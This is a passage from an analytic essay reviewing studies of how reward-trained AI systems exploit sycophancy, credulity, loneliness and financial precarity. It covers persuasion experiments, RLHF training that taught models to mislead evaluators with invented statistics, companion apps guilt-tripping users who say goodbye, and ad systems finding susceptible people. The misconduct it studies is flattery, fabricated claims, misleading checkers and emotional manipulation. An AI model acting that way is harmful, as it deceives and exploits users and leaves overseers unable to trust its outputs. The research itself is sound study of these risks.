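All of these ratings have a more innocent explanation. People who describe a painful quarrel may want comfort and know they are getting it, like the user who asks a chatbot to praise his poem. Anthropic partly supports this reading by stressing that users in the risky conversations were not passive victims. They asked Claude what to do, whether they were wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. The preference data also support it, since much of the extra approval for agreement went to replies that correctly agreed with the user.

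Other results fit less well with the idea that people mainly wanted comfort, since a warm, human-sounding style should then have raised their ratings. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the style separately from the verdict. Style alone made no significant difference to how highly people rated the replies or how willing they were to return, but ratings rose when the reply told people they had done nothing wrong.

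Participants also often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them seem to have mistaken its flattery for an impartial judgment. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its endorsement increased their certainty that they were right and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship.

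Users' regret about their actions supports the same conclusion. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later disowned them. They had wanted help, but in hindsight they rejected the help they got. They are a small minority of users, and nobody knows how many others sent similar messages and were glad they did.

In a direct test, each participant would rate replies about their own quarrel and about a stranger's. The difference in how much they favoured endorsement would show how much of the reward comes from being the person endorsed. Researchers could then tell participants that the chatbot had been set to take their side, and ask them to rate the replies again. Participants who had knowingly wanted support should give the same ratings as before.

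The second rating would be less informative for people who believe a delusion. They may take the disclosure as part of the conspiracy, and their approval will probably last as long as the belief does.

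## Credulity: what persuasion tests show

Credulity means believing more readily than the evidence warrants. Some people are credulous by temperament, but almost anyone becomes so when short of time or dealing with an unfamiliar subject. If training rewards a system for changing minds, or for sales and votes that depend on changing them, credulity is an obvious weakness for it to exploit. Agreeing with users would mostly leave their beliefs unchanged, but the system can persuade them with claims they can't check.

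People can be persuaded without being exploited. *Just the Facts* (2026) shows how far reasons alone can shift beliefs. In its experiments, an AI talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by an average of 11.6 points when the AI only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Neither result differed detectably from that of the standard version. The AI did clearly worse only when it was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

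Most of those participants would presumably endorse the change later, so these cases don't meet the second condition for exploitation, that the person's considered judgement rejects the output. A system does meet this condition when it earns reward from claims people would stop believing if they could check them.

### Whether false claims pay

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation.

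The team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. They then used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn, a method called best-of-N selection. With this method, two open Llama models moved opinion a further 2.3 points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for selection to help much. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

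The team also had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Selection for persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which hadn't made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 percentage points. The largest loss of accuracy came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

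The best predictor of persuasion was the number of claims, with each extra one adding about 0.3 points. The falsehoods themselves probably did not change people's minds. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, they found no sign that having more false ones among them helped. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Most likely, the reward favoured making more claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. Deference spread similarly in the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, where the reward did not score it directly.

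Even so, a model that runs out of facts can keep earning reward by inventing them. Participants would presumably have given an invented claim little weight if they had checked it, so the model is rewarded because they didn't check, even if a true claim would have worked as well.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, voters or followers, who each chose between two messages, and training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, nine of the ten measures of bad behaviour rose, including misrepresentation of products and disinformation in campaign statements. The tenth, disinformation in Llama's social media posts, fell from 7.8% to as little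 as 5.5%.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6% under the training method that raised it most. Disinformation in Qwen's posts had the largest relative rise, 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's headline election figures also come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share was Llama's, and the accompanying 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, which again suggests that falsehood can become more common even when it isn't what the audience rewards.

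The simulated customers saw only the messages, so they couldn't tell true claims from invented ones. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention that material. Another promised "high-quality materials", which a buyer could hardly check. In El and Zou's test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56% of 925 paired comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that people believed the false details.

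### Wrong answers that look right

An earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested people who were trying to catch errors. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and they paid evaluators more for judging the output correctly. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether a model had produced the output before or after its training.

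Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
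| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models misled people far less often and gave more correct outputs. The flawed reward therefore caused much of the effect.

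This comes close to meeting both conditions for exploitation with real people. The evaluators were more likely to accept wrong answers because they lacked time and expertise, and since they were paid to find the truth, they would surely have rejected those answers if they had known they were wrong. Their weakness came mostly from the situation, since few readers can check an argument against a passage of several thousand words in three minutes. Chatbot users have no such deadline, but they often ask because they don't know the subject, and nobody pays them to look for mistakes.

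People might still protect themselves by learning which advisers to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants discussed five questions with a chatbot that had a record of being right, wrong, or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 38% of the time and one with a bad record 48%, and the team concluded that a good record then gave no advantage.

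Someone who takes bad advice about a supplement or a quarrel may never get that kind of feedback. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success in these conversations, so a model rewarded for being believed may also become sycophantic.

### Who is moved

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, error rates rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't account for the result. However, all the evaluators had relevant experience, and the team didn't compare more capable evaluators with less capable ones.

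Jones and colleagues found that people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, were best at resisting persuasion. Knowledge may help too, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson offered some protection. Both results make it more plausible, but do not show, that people with less education or poorer reading skills are easier to mislead.

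The broadest comparison of groups comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a stable and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented dietary supplements. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

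The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, out of those who initially leaned the other way. The percentages follow from the counts and odds ratios in the paper.

| Subject | Cards only | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

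Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). In the policy conversations, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise. The instruction made no significant difference to how many people switched sides on policy or finance, but it did in the health test.

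Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging an opposing group or casting doubt on people's sources of information was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting. But training that rewards persuasion could lead a model to drop its least effective tactics and keep the ones that work. A safety test that only counted manipulative phrases might then show an improvement even if the model had become more persuasive.

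The efficacy figures don't measure harm. The model argued for a randomly chosen side, and someone who moves to a safer fund after a useful discussion hasn't been exploited. The AI also looks weaker in comparison with the health cards, which were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they imitated customer reviews.

Results differed mostly between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money in the health and policy tests, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. But the team pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus rather than how strongly the AI influenced them.

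The team also asked participants about their AI literacy and, in the finance test, whether they understood interest, inflation and the risk of buying a single stock. The reported tests compare conditions and countries, but don't compare participants who answered these questions well with those who answered badly. That comparison would be a good first step in finding out whether financial inexperience makes people easier to persuade.

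There is little evidence so far that vulnerable people are more easily persuaded. These experiments establish no such pattern for old age, loneliness or financial stress. Their samples may hide one, because researchers recruited mostly online workers and students and often screened them. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a writing test, and Jones and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks. This screening removes careless answers, but it can also exclude people who read poorly or struggle to concentrate.

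Evidence on targeting is a little better, at least for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, including their existing opinion and, in later experiments, their age, education and trust in AI. This added 0.4 points to persuasion on average and never more than 1 point. Targeting increases reward only if different people reward different replies, as the simulated users did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a long list of facts works on nearly everyone, a system gains little by finding out who is credulous. The result might differ for a person in debt or in mourning, whose situation is more revealing than their age or party.

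### Open arguments and hidden ones

AI can now persuade people better than specialists can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, in nearly 20,000 conversations. The AI also got people to give more real money to charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

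Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

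This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly talk its users into almost anything. A tactic that hardly changes what people do also earns little extra reward, so training reinforces it only weakly. Tadepalli argues more broadly that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of how much the chatbot argued. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the intent to persuade made no detectable difference, so openness alone may not explain much of the gap.

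The covert chatbot also had a harder task than a system exploiting an existing weakness would, because it had to push people away from what they believed. A chatbot that tells a gambler his luck will turn, or a suspicious man that his neighbours are watching him, supports a belief he already holds. The sycophancy evidence suggests that people often reward such support.

An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points and the rest not at all. Velez and colleagues report no such group, and their chatbot had not been trained to find one. But in simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to treat a group of users differently even when they made up only 2% of the total.

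Many rewards don't require a lasting change of mind. In a follow-up to one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained after a month. This fading limits a political campaign, but a seller or scammer needs people to be convinced only until they pay. A system rewarded for purchases could therefore earn reward from brief credulity that an opinion survey weeks later would miss.

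## Dependence: companion chatbots and loneliness

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they earn more the longer people keep coming back. People also use general-purpose chatbots for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT.

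### Use, habit, attachment and dependence

A person is dependent on something when they find it hard to cut down on it even though it does them little good or some harm. Heavy use, habit and attachment don't by themselves amount to dependence. A widow who talks to a companion app every night is a heavy user. If she opens it at nine o'clock without thinking, she has a habit, and if she would miss the character, she is attached to it.

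*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists six signs from research on behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, has to increase to keep its effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and resumes after they try to quit. The team found signs such as conflict and relapse in 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Such posts show that some people feel dependent, but not how many. Shen and colleagues also cite critics who doubt the idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence that it disrupts people's lives.

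The widow may need the app less and visit less if it helps her rebuild her social life, but she keeps visiting if she comes to rely on it. A reward based on session length or retention (whether users come back) can therefore be higher for a reply that deepens her reliance than for one that encourages her to ring her sister, especially if the reward counts visits over months.

### An early chatbot selected for engagement

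The system that Irvine and colleagues tested on Chai's app in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's chatbots, but the team described its reward in detail.

The team trained the reward model to predict whether a conversation would continue. They labelled the last reply or two before the user left as failures, even if the user left because it was bedtime. A reply that kept a departing user talking could therefore get a better label than a kind goodnight.

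The version that worked best also predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one. Thirty days after their first chat, 30.3% more users were active with this version than without a reward model. A version that predicted only whether the conversation would continue produced longer conversations but raised retention by just 12.1%. One that predicted only whether users would accept the reply hardly lengthened conversations, yet raised retention by 24.7%. Much of the gain in retention therefore probably came from avoiding replies that users disliked, which is good service. The team didn't measure loneliness or dependence, so it is unclear whether any of the gain came from people who found it hard to stop.

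The system used the reward to choose one of four drafts, a method called best-of-N selection, so the chatbot itself did not learn from the reward. It had learned to write from novels and other text.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

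On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

The team then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

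| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
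| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The companion ignored the goodbye in a further 3% of the manipulative replies, a tactic the team did not test on people.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked by making them curious, and was as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The other tactics made people angry enough to write back. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as they would be to a person.

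These replies kept people chatting after they had said they wanted to go. Many of those people would probably reject the tactics on reflection, which would meet one of the two conditions for exploitation. The other is that a weakness raises the reward, and the most likely weaknesses here are curiosity and politeness, which nearly everyone has. The team did not test whether lonely people stayed longer than others, and staying another minute or so is much less serious than dependence.

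De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' replies came from optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning on examples. Two details fit poorly with strong optimization for time spent chatting. The hint kept people longest, but the apps used it less often than complaints about leaving too soon. And Chai, whose researchers had published a reward for continued conversation, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps. Replies in which a companion grabs the user's arm also read like romantic fiction, so the models may have picked them up from their training text. Weak optimization could still have made such replies more common.

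If a company did train its chatbot on retention, the training would probably remove the pleas and the pretended restraint, because they make people want to quit. The hint would be more likely to remain, since it kept people longest without measurably increasing their intention to quit.

### People who tried to leave

Ending a relationship with an AI companion can be harder than ending a single conversation. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because its animated characters seemed so alive. Another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI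 companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. The threat scared her even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person.

Interviews with users can't establish Chen and Hiniker's conclusion that companies design companions to hold on to their users. The companions' behaviour may have had different causes in different products. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The threat may therefore have come from the character's description or from similar scenes in the model's training text.

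On another app, BIMOBIMO, a woman's companion would block her during arguments until she won him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company chose the message limit, but the interviews don't show whether it also trained or instructed the companion to argue.

Character.AI's account-deletion screen was more clearly designed to have this effect. Shen and colleagues quote its warning that users would lose "the love that we shared". The warning is part of the app's interface rather than a companion's reply, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it.

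The study can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited the 16 participants through online forums and approached some who had posted publicly about their relationships. Some participants had general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as companions.

### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can increase while liking decreases. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this also happens with chatbots.

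The researchers adjusted the internal signals of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the higher settings, it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers chose these settings themselves, so the model did not learn the behaviour from participants' reactions. In the main trial, they randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

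After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder models more. Signs that people wanted AI companionship did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking models were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with colder ones, and this difference grew. At the end, they were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet their sense that the model understood them declined faster, and their emotional health, loneliness and social connections were no better or worse.

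Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to want the model more over the month while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. This happened with colder models too, but relationship-seeking models produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was about one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder model.

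This pattern is not enough to diagnose dependence, because the team measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and the average rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The team also told participants when to talk to the model, so the trial could not show how often they would have returned by choice.

Even so, the results suggest that the choice of reward would affect which behaviour training favours. Ratings from a first conversation overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later, and using later ratings would correct part of that error. A reward based on return visits might not correct it if people keep coming back even as they enjoy the model less.

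Moderately relationship-seeking models also scored highest on both appeal and attachment, while the most extreme setting put people off. A company that trained only for appeal could therefore unintentionally end up near the level that creates the most attachment. By the team's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from unmodified Llama to that level. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain this, but they did not test it.

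### Heavy use and loneliness

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of how people used ChatGPT and a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

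People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. The researchers set the two voices' personalities with written instructions, so the difference between them came from prompting, not from training on these users' reactions.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or other events could explain both changes. After adjustment for their starting levels, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, and someone having a bad month might both talk to a chatbot more and become lonelier.

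At the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. These advantages diminished among heavier users, especially with the neutral voice. Random assignment does not fully rule out other explanations for these differences, because the voices also changed how long people talked.

The effects also depended on how people were doing at the start:

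- People who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot after a week became less so with the engaging voice than with text. This is the opposite of what one would expect if warmth always deepened dependence.
- Personal conversations also reduced dependence among these people, compared with conversations on topics they chose themselves. But among people who had socialized little to begin with, personal conversations went with even less contact with others.
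- People who had used companion apps before the trial ended it more dependent on ChatGPT.
- People who tend to become strongly attached to others ended it lonelier.

The last two results come from exploratory analyses and do not establish causes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial completed it, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. Even among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given cue. For a few, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide these people, just as it would hide the one Claude conversation in 300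 that involved a severely vulnerable user. Over three months, most of the heavy users changed little in how often they showed emotional cues, but some showed them more often and others less.

### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, had earlier found that AI companions relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In part of that research, participants talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

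Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed described similar relief. An autistic man said his companion seemed to understand his problems with his family and that the help with his mental health was worth the $40 he paid. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made up the trip, but she no longer felt lonely.

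A chatbot can provide this kind of relief without making someone less lonely a month later. This is consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no lasting benefit. Their relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly more than the colder ones did right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. About a third of the respondents had used AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported the results in November. A survey like this cannot establish what causes the link. There are at least three possible explanations, and all of them could be true.

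Lonely people may simply use companions more. The OpenAI and MIT trial gives this some support, because participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The trial set everyone a minimum amount of daily use, which may have weakened the correlation. Lonelier participants also had more emotional conversations.

Companions may also make people lonelier. This could explain the link between heavy use and loneliness in that trial, but so could people turning to a chatbot as they become lonelier. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence because they used random assignment, and they found that making a chatbot more relationship-seeking had no effect on loneliness or social connection. But they compared warmer chatbots with colder ones, and a month may be too short for friendships to lapse. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized experiment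 in which a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people for some groups.

The remaining explanation is that training may favour replies that keep lonely people coming back. Only this one would amount to exploitation, and it has the least direct evidence. The Chai experiment showed that selecting replies for engagement raises retention, and the experiments on goodbyes showed that some manipulative replies keep users chatting longer than neutral ones do. Neither compared lonely users with others. To test this explanation, researchers could send the same replies to lonely people and to similar people who aren't lonely, and measure whether replies that cling or discourage outside friendships bring the lonely people back more often. They would also need to show that training on return visits makes such replies more common.

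## Precarity: advertising, gambling offers and pay

A companion app gains reward from a user's loneliness only while the user keeps coming back, but a system can gain reward from a user's shortage of money through a single click, bet or accepted job. People are precarious when their income or housing is insecure and they have few alternatives if they lose either. This isn't the same as having little money. A pensioner with a small but guaranteed income isn't precarious in this sense, while a well-paid freelancer with no savings and no work next month may be.

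Someone whose rent is due on Friday may value £100 today more than £150 next month, so an expensive loan looks better to them than to a neighbour with savings. A bet offers a small chance of paying off everything they owe. A dubious job advertisement is worth answering when no other job is available, and a badly paid task is better than none. A system rewarded for applications, deposits or accepted tasks can therefore earn more reward from people in need.

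An AI system often earns less reward from people in financial precarity. People without money book few holidays, and lenders lose money on borrowers who never repay. Precarity raises the reward mainly when need makes people accept an offer and whoever made the offer profits even if things later go badly for those people.

### How an advertising system chooses its audience

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) divides online advertising into two stages. First the advertiser chooses an audience, for instance by age or interests, and sets a budget and a goal such as clicks or purchases. Then the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement.

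In simplified form, the second stage works like this each time someone opens a page:

1. The platform gathers all the advertisements whose chosen audience includes this person.
2. A model trained on past reactions predicts how likely the person is to respond to each one.
3. The platform multiplies that probability by the advertiser's bid, the amount it will pay for a response.
4. The advertisement with the highest result wins the space.
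5. The person's reaction becomes new training data.

In an invented example, an online casino bids £40 for each new customer who deposits money, and a supermarket bids 50p for each click. The model estimates that most people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of depositing and a 1 in 100 chance of clicking on the supermarket's advertisement. Multiplying each bid by its probability gives 0.4p for the casino and 0.5p for the supermarket, so most people see the supermarket's advertisement. But for a man who has spent the week trying to win back his losses, the model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of depositing. That raises the casino's score to 4p, so he sees the casino's advertisement.

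The casino may have asked only to reach adults, but the advertisements the man clicked last week may be enough to predict that he will deposit money. This is in effect best-of-N selection with advertisements in place of drafts, and it can single out susceptible people without anyone asking it to.

The same procedure could show him an advertisement for debt advice. But a charity that bids £5 for each enquiry would have its advertisement shown only if he were more than eight times as likely to contact the charity as to deposit money with the casino.

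### Who saw harmful advertisements on Facebook

Ali and colleagues recorded the advertisements that 132 US Facebook users saw on their computers for three months each, between November 2021 and September 2022. They and their assistants sorted about 32,600 of them by hand. Participants disliked four kinds more than ordinary product advertisements: deceptive offers, clickbait, products that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit, and sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. In monthly surveys, participants reported disliking 49% of the deceptive advertisements and 29% of the ordinary ones.

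These four "problematic" kinds made up 12% of what the average participant saw, but they were unevenly spread. 36 people accounted for 80% of all views of deceptive advertisements, compared with 60 people for ordinary advertisements.

To isolate Facebook's part in this, the team looked separately at advertisements that any adult in the US was eligible to see. About 22% of the problematic advertisements were of this kind. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's share of problematic advertisements was, after adjusting for the other characteristics.

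| Group | Kind of advertisement | All advertisements | Only those open to every US adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980 | All four problematic kinds | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Women | All four problematic kinds | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Black participants | Clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic participants | Deceptive | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

Older people received more problematic advertisements even when no advertiser had targeted them, so Facebook's delivery system contributed to the difference. Advertisers contributed too, since those behind deceptive, clickbait and financial advertisements included older age groups in their targeting more often than sellers of ordinary products did. Women saw fewer problematic advertisements mostly because they saw fewer financial ones, which isn't necessarily an advantage, since these ranged from high-interest loans to savings accounts.

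Ali and colleagues attribute the extra clickbait that Black participants saw to advertisers' choices, because the difference wasn't statistically significant among advertisements open to everyone. That conclusion is weak, since restricting the analysis to those advertisements hardly changed the estimate and mainly made it less precise. The result for Hispanic participants comes from only 16 people.

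The study can't show how much of the inequality came from advertisers and how much from Facebook, partly because advertisers often let Facebook choose the audience. Up to a quarter of the ads on sensitive subjects other than finance used lookalike audiences, where the advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them. If a casino supplied a list of its most profitable customers, Facebook would find people who resemble heavy losers.

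The study shows unequal exposure, but it doesn't show that Facebook's model had found a weakness. Older people may respond more to clickbait, and the model may have learned this, but the team didn't measure responses. Or other advertisers may pay more to reach younger people, so that clickbait ads face less competition for older people, but the team couldn't see the bids. The study also provides little evidence about precarity, because it didn't measure income, and education made no significant difference.

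Facebook's engineers could use the company's own records to distinguish between these explanations. They could rerun past auctions with the same bids but give everyone the same predicted chance of responding to a given advertisement. If older people no longer received an extra share of clickbait, the predictions had caused the difference. To test for precarity, the engineers could compare the advertisements the same people saw before and after signs of money trouble, such as a first click on an advertisement for an emergency loan. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban on exploiting people's economic situation would need this kind of evidence.

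### Scam advertisements and the people who click on them

Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters investigated in November 2025 (reprinted in full in Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*). In one document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day. A later Reuters report, summarized by Fortune (2025), put Meta's 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content at about $3 billion.

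The documents also say that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalizes advertisements by interest. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a deployed advertising system finds susceptible people. Clicking on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme raises the predicted chance that the person will click on another, which makes them a more valuable target for the next scammer.

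Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate rough and said it was too inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. He did not dispute the point about clicks in any of his quoted replies.

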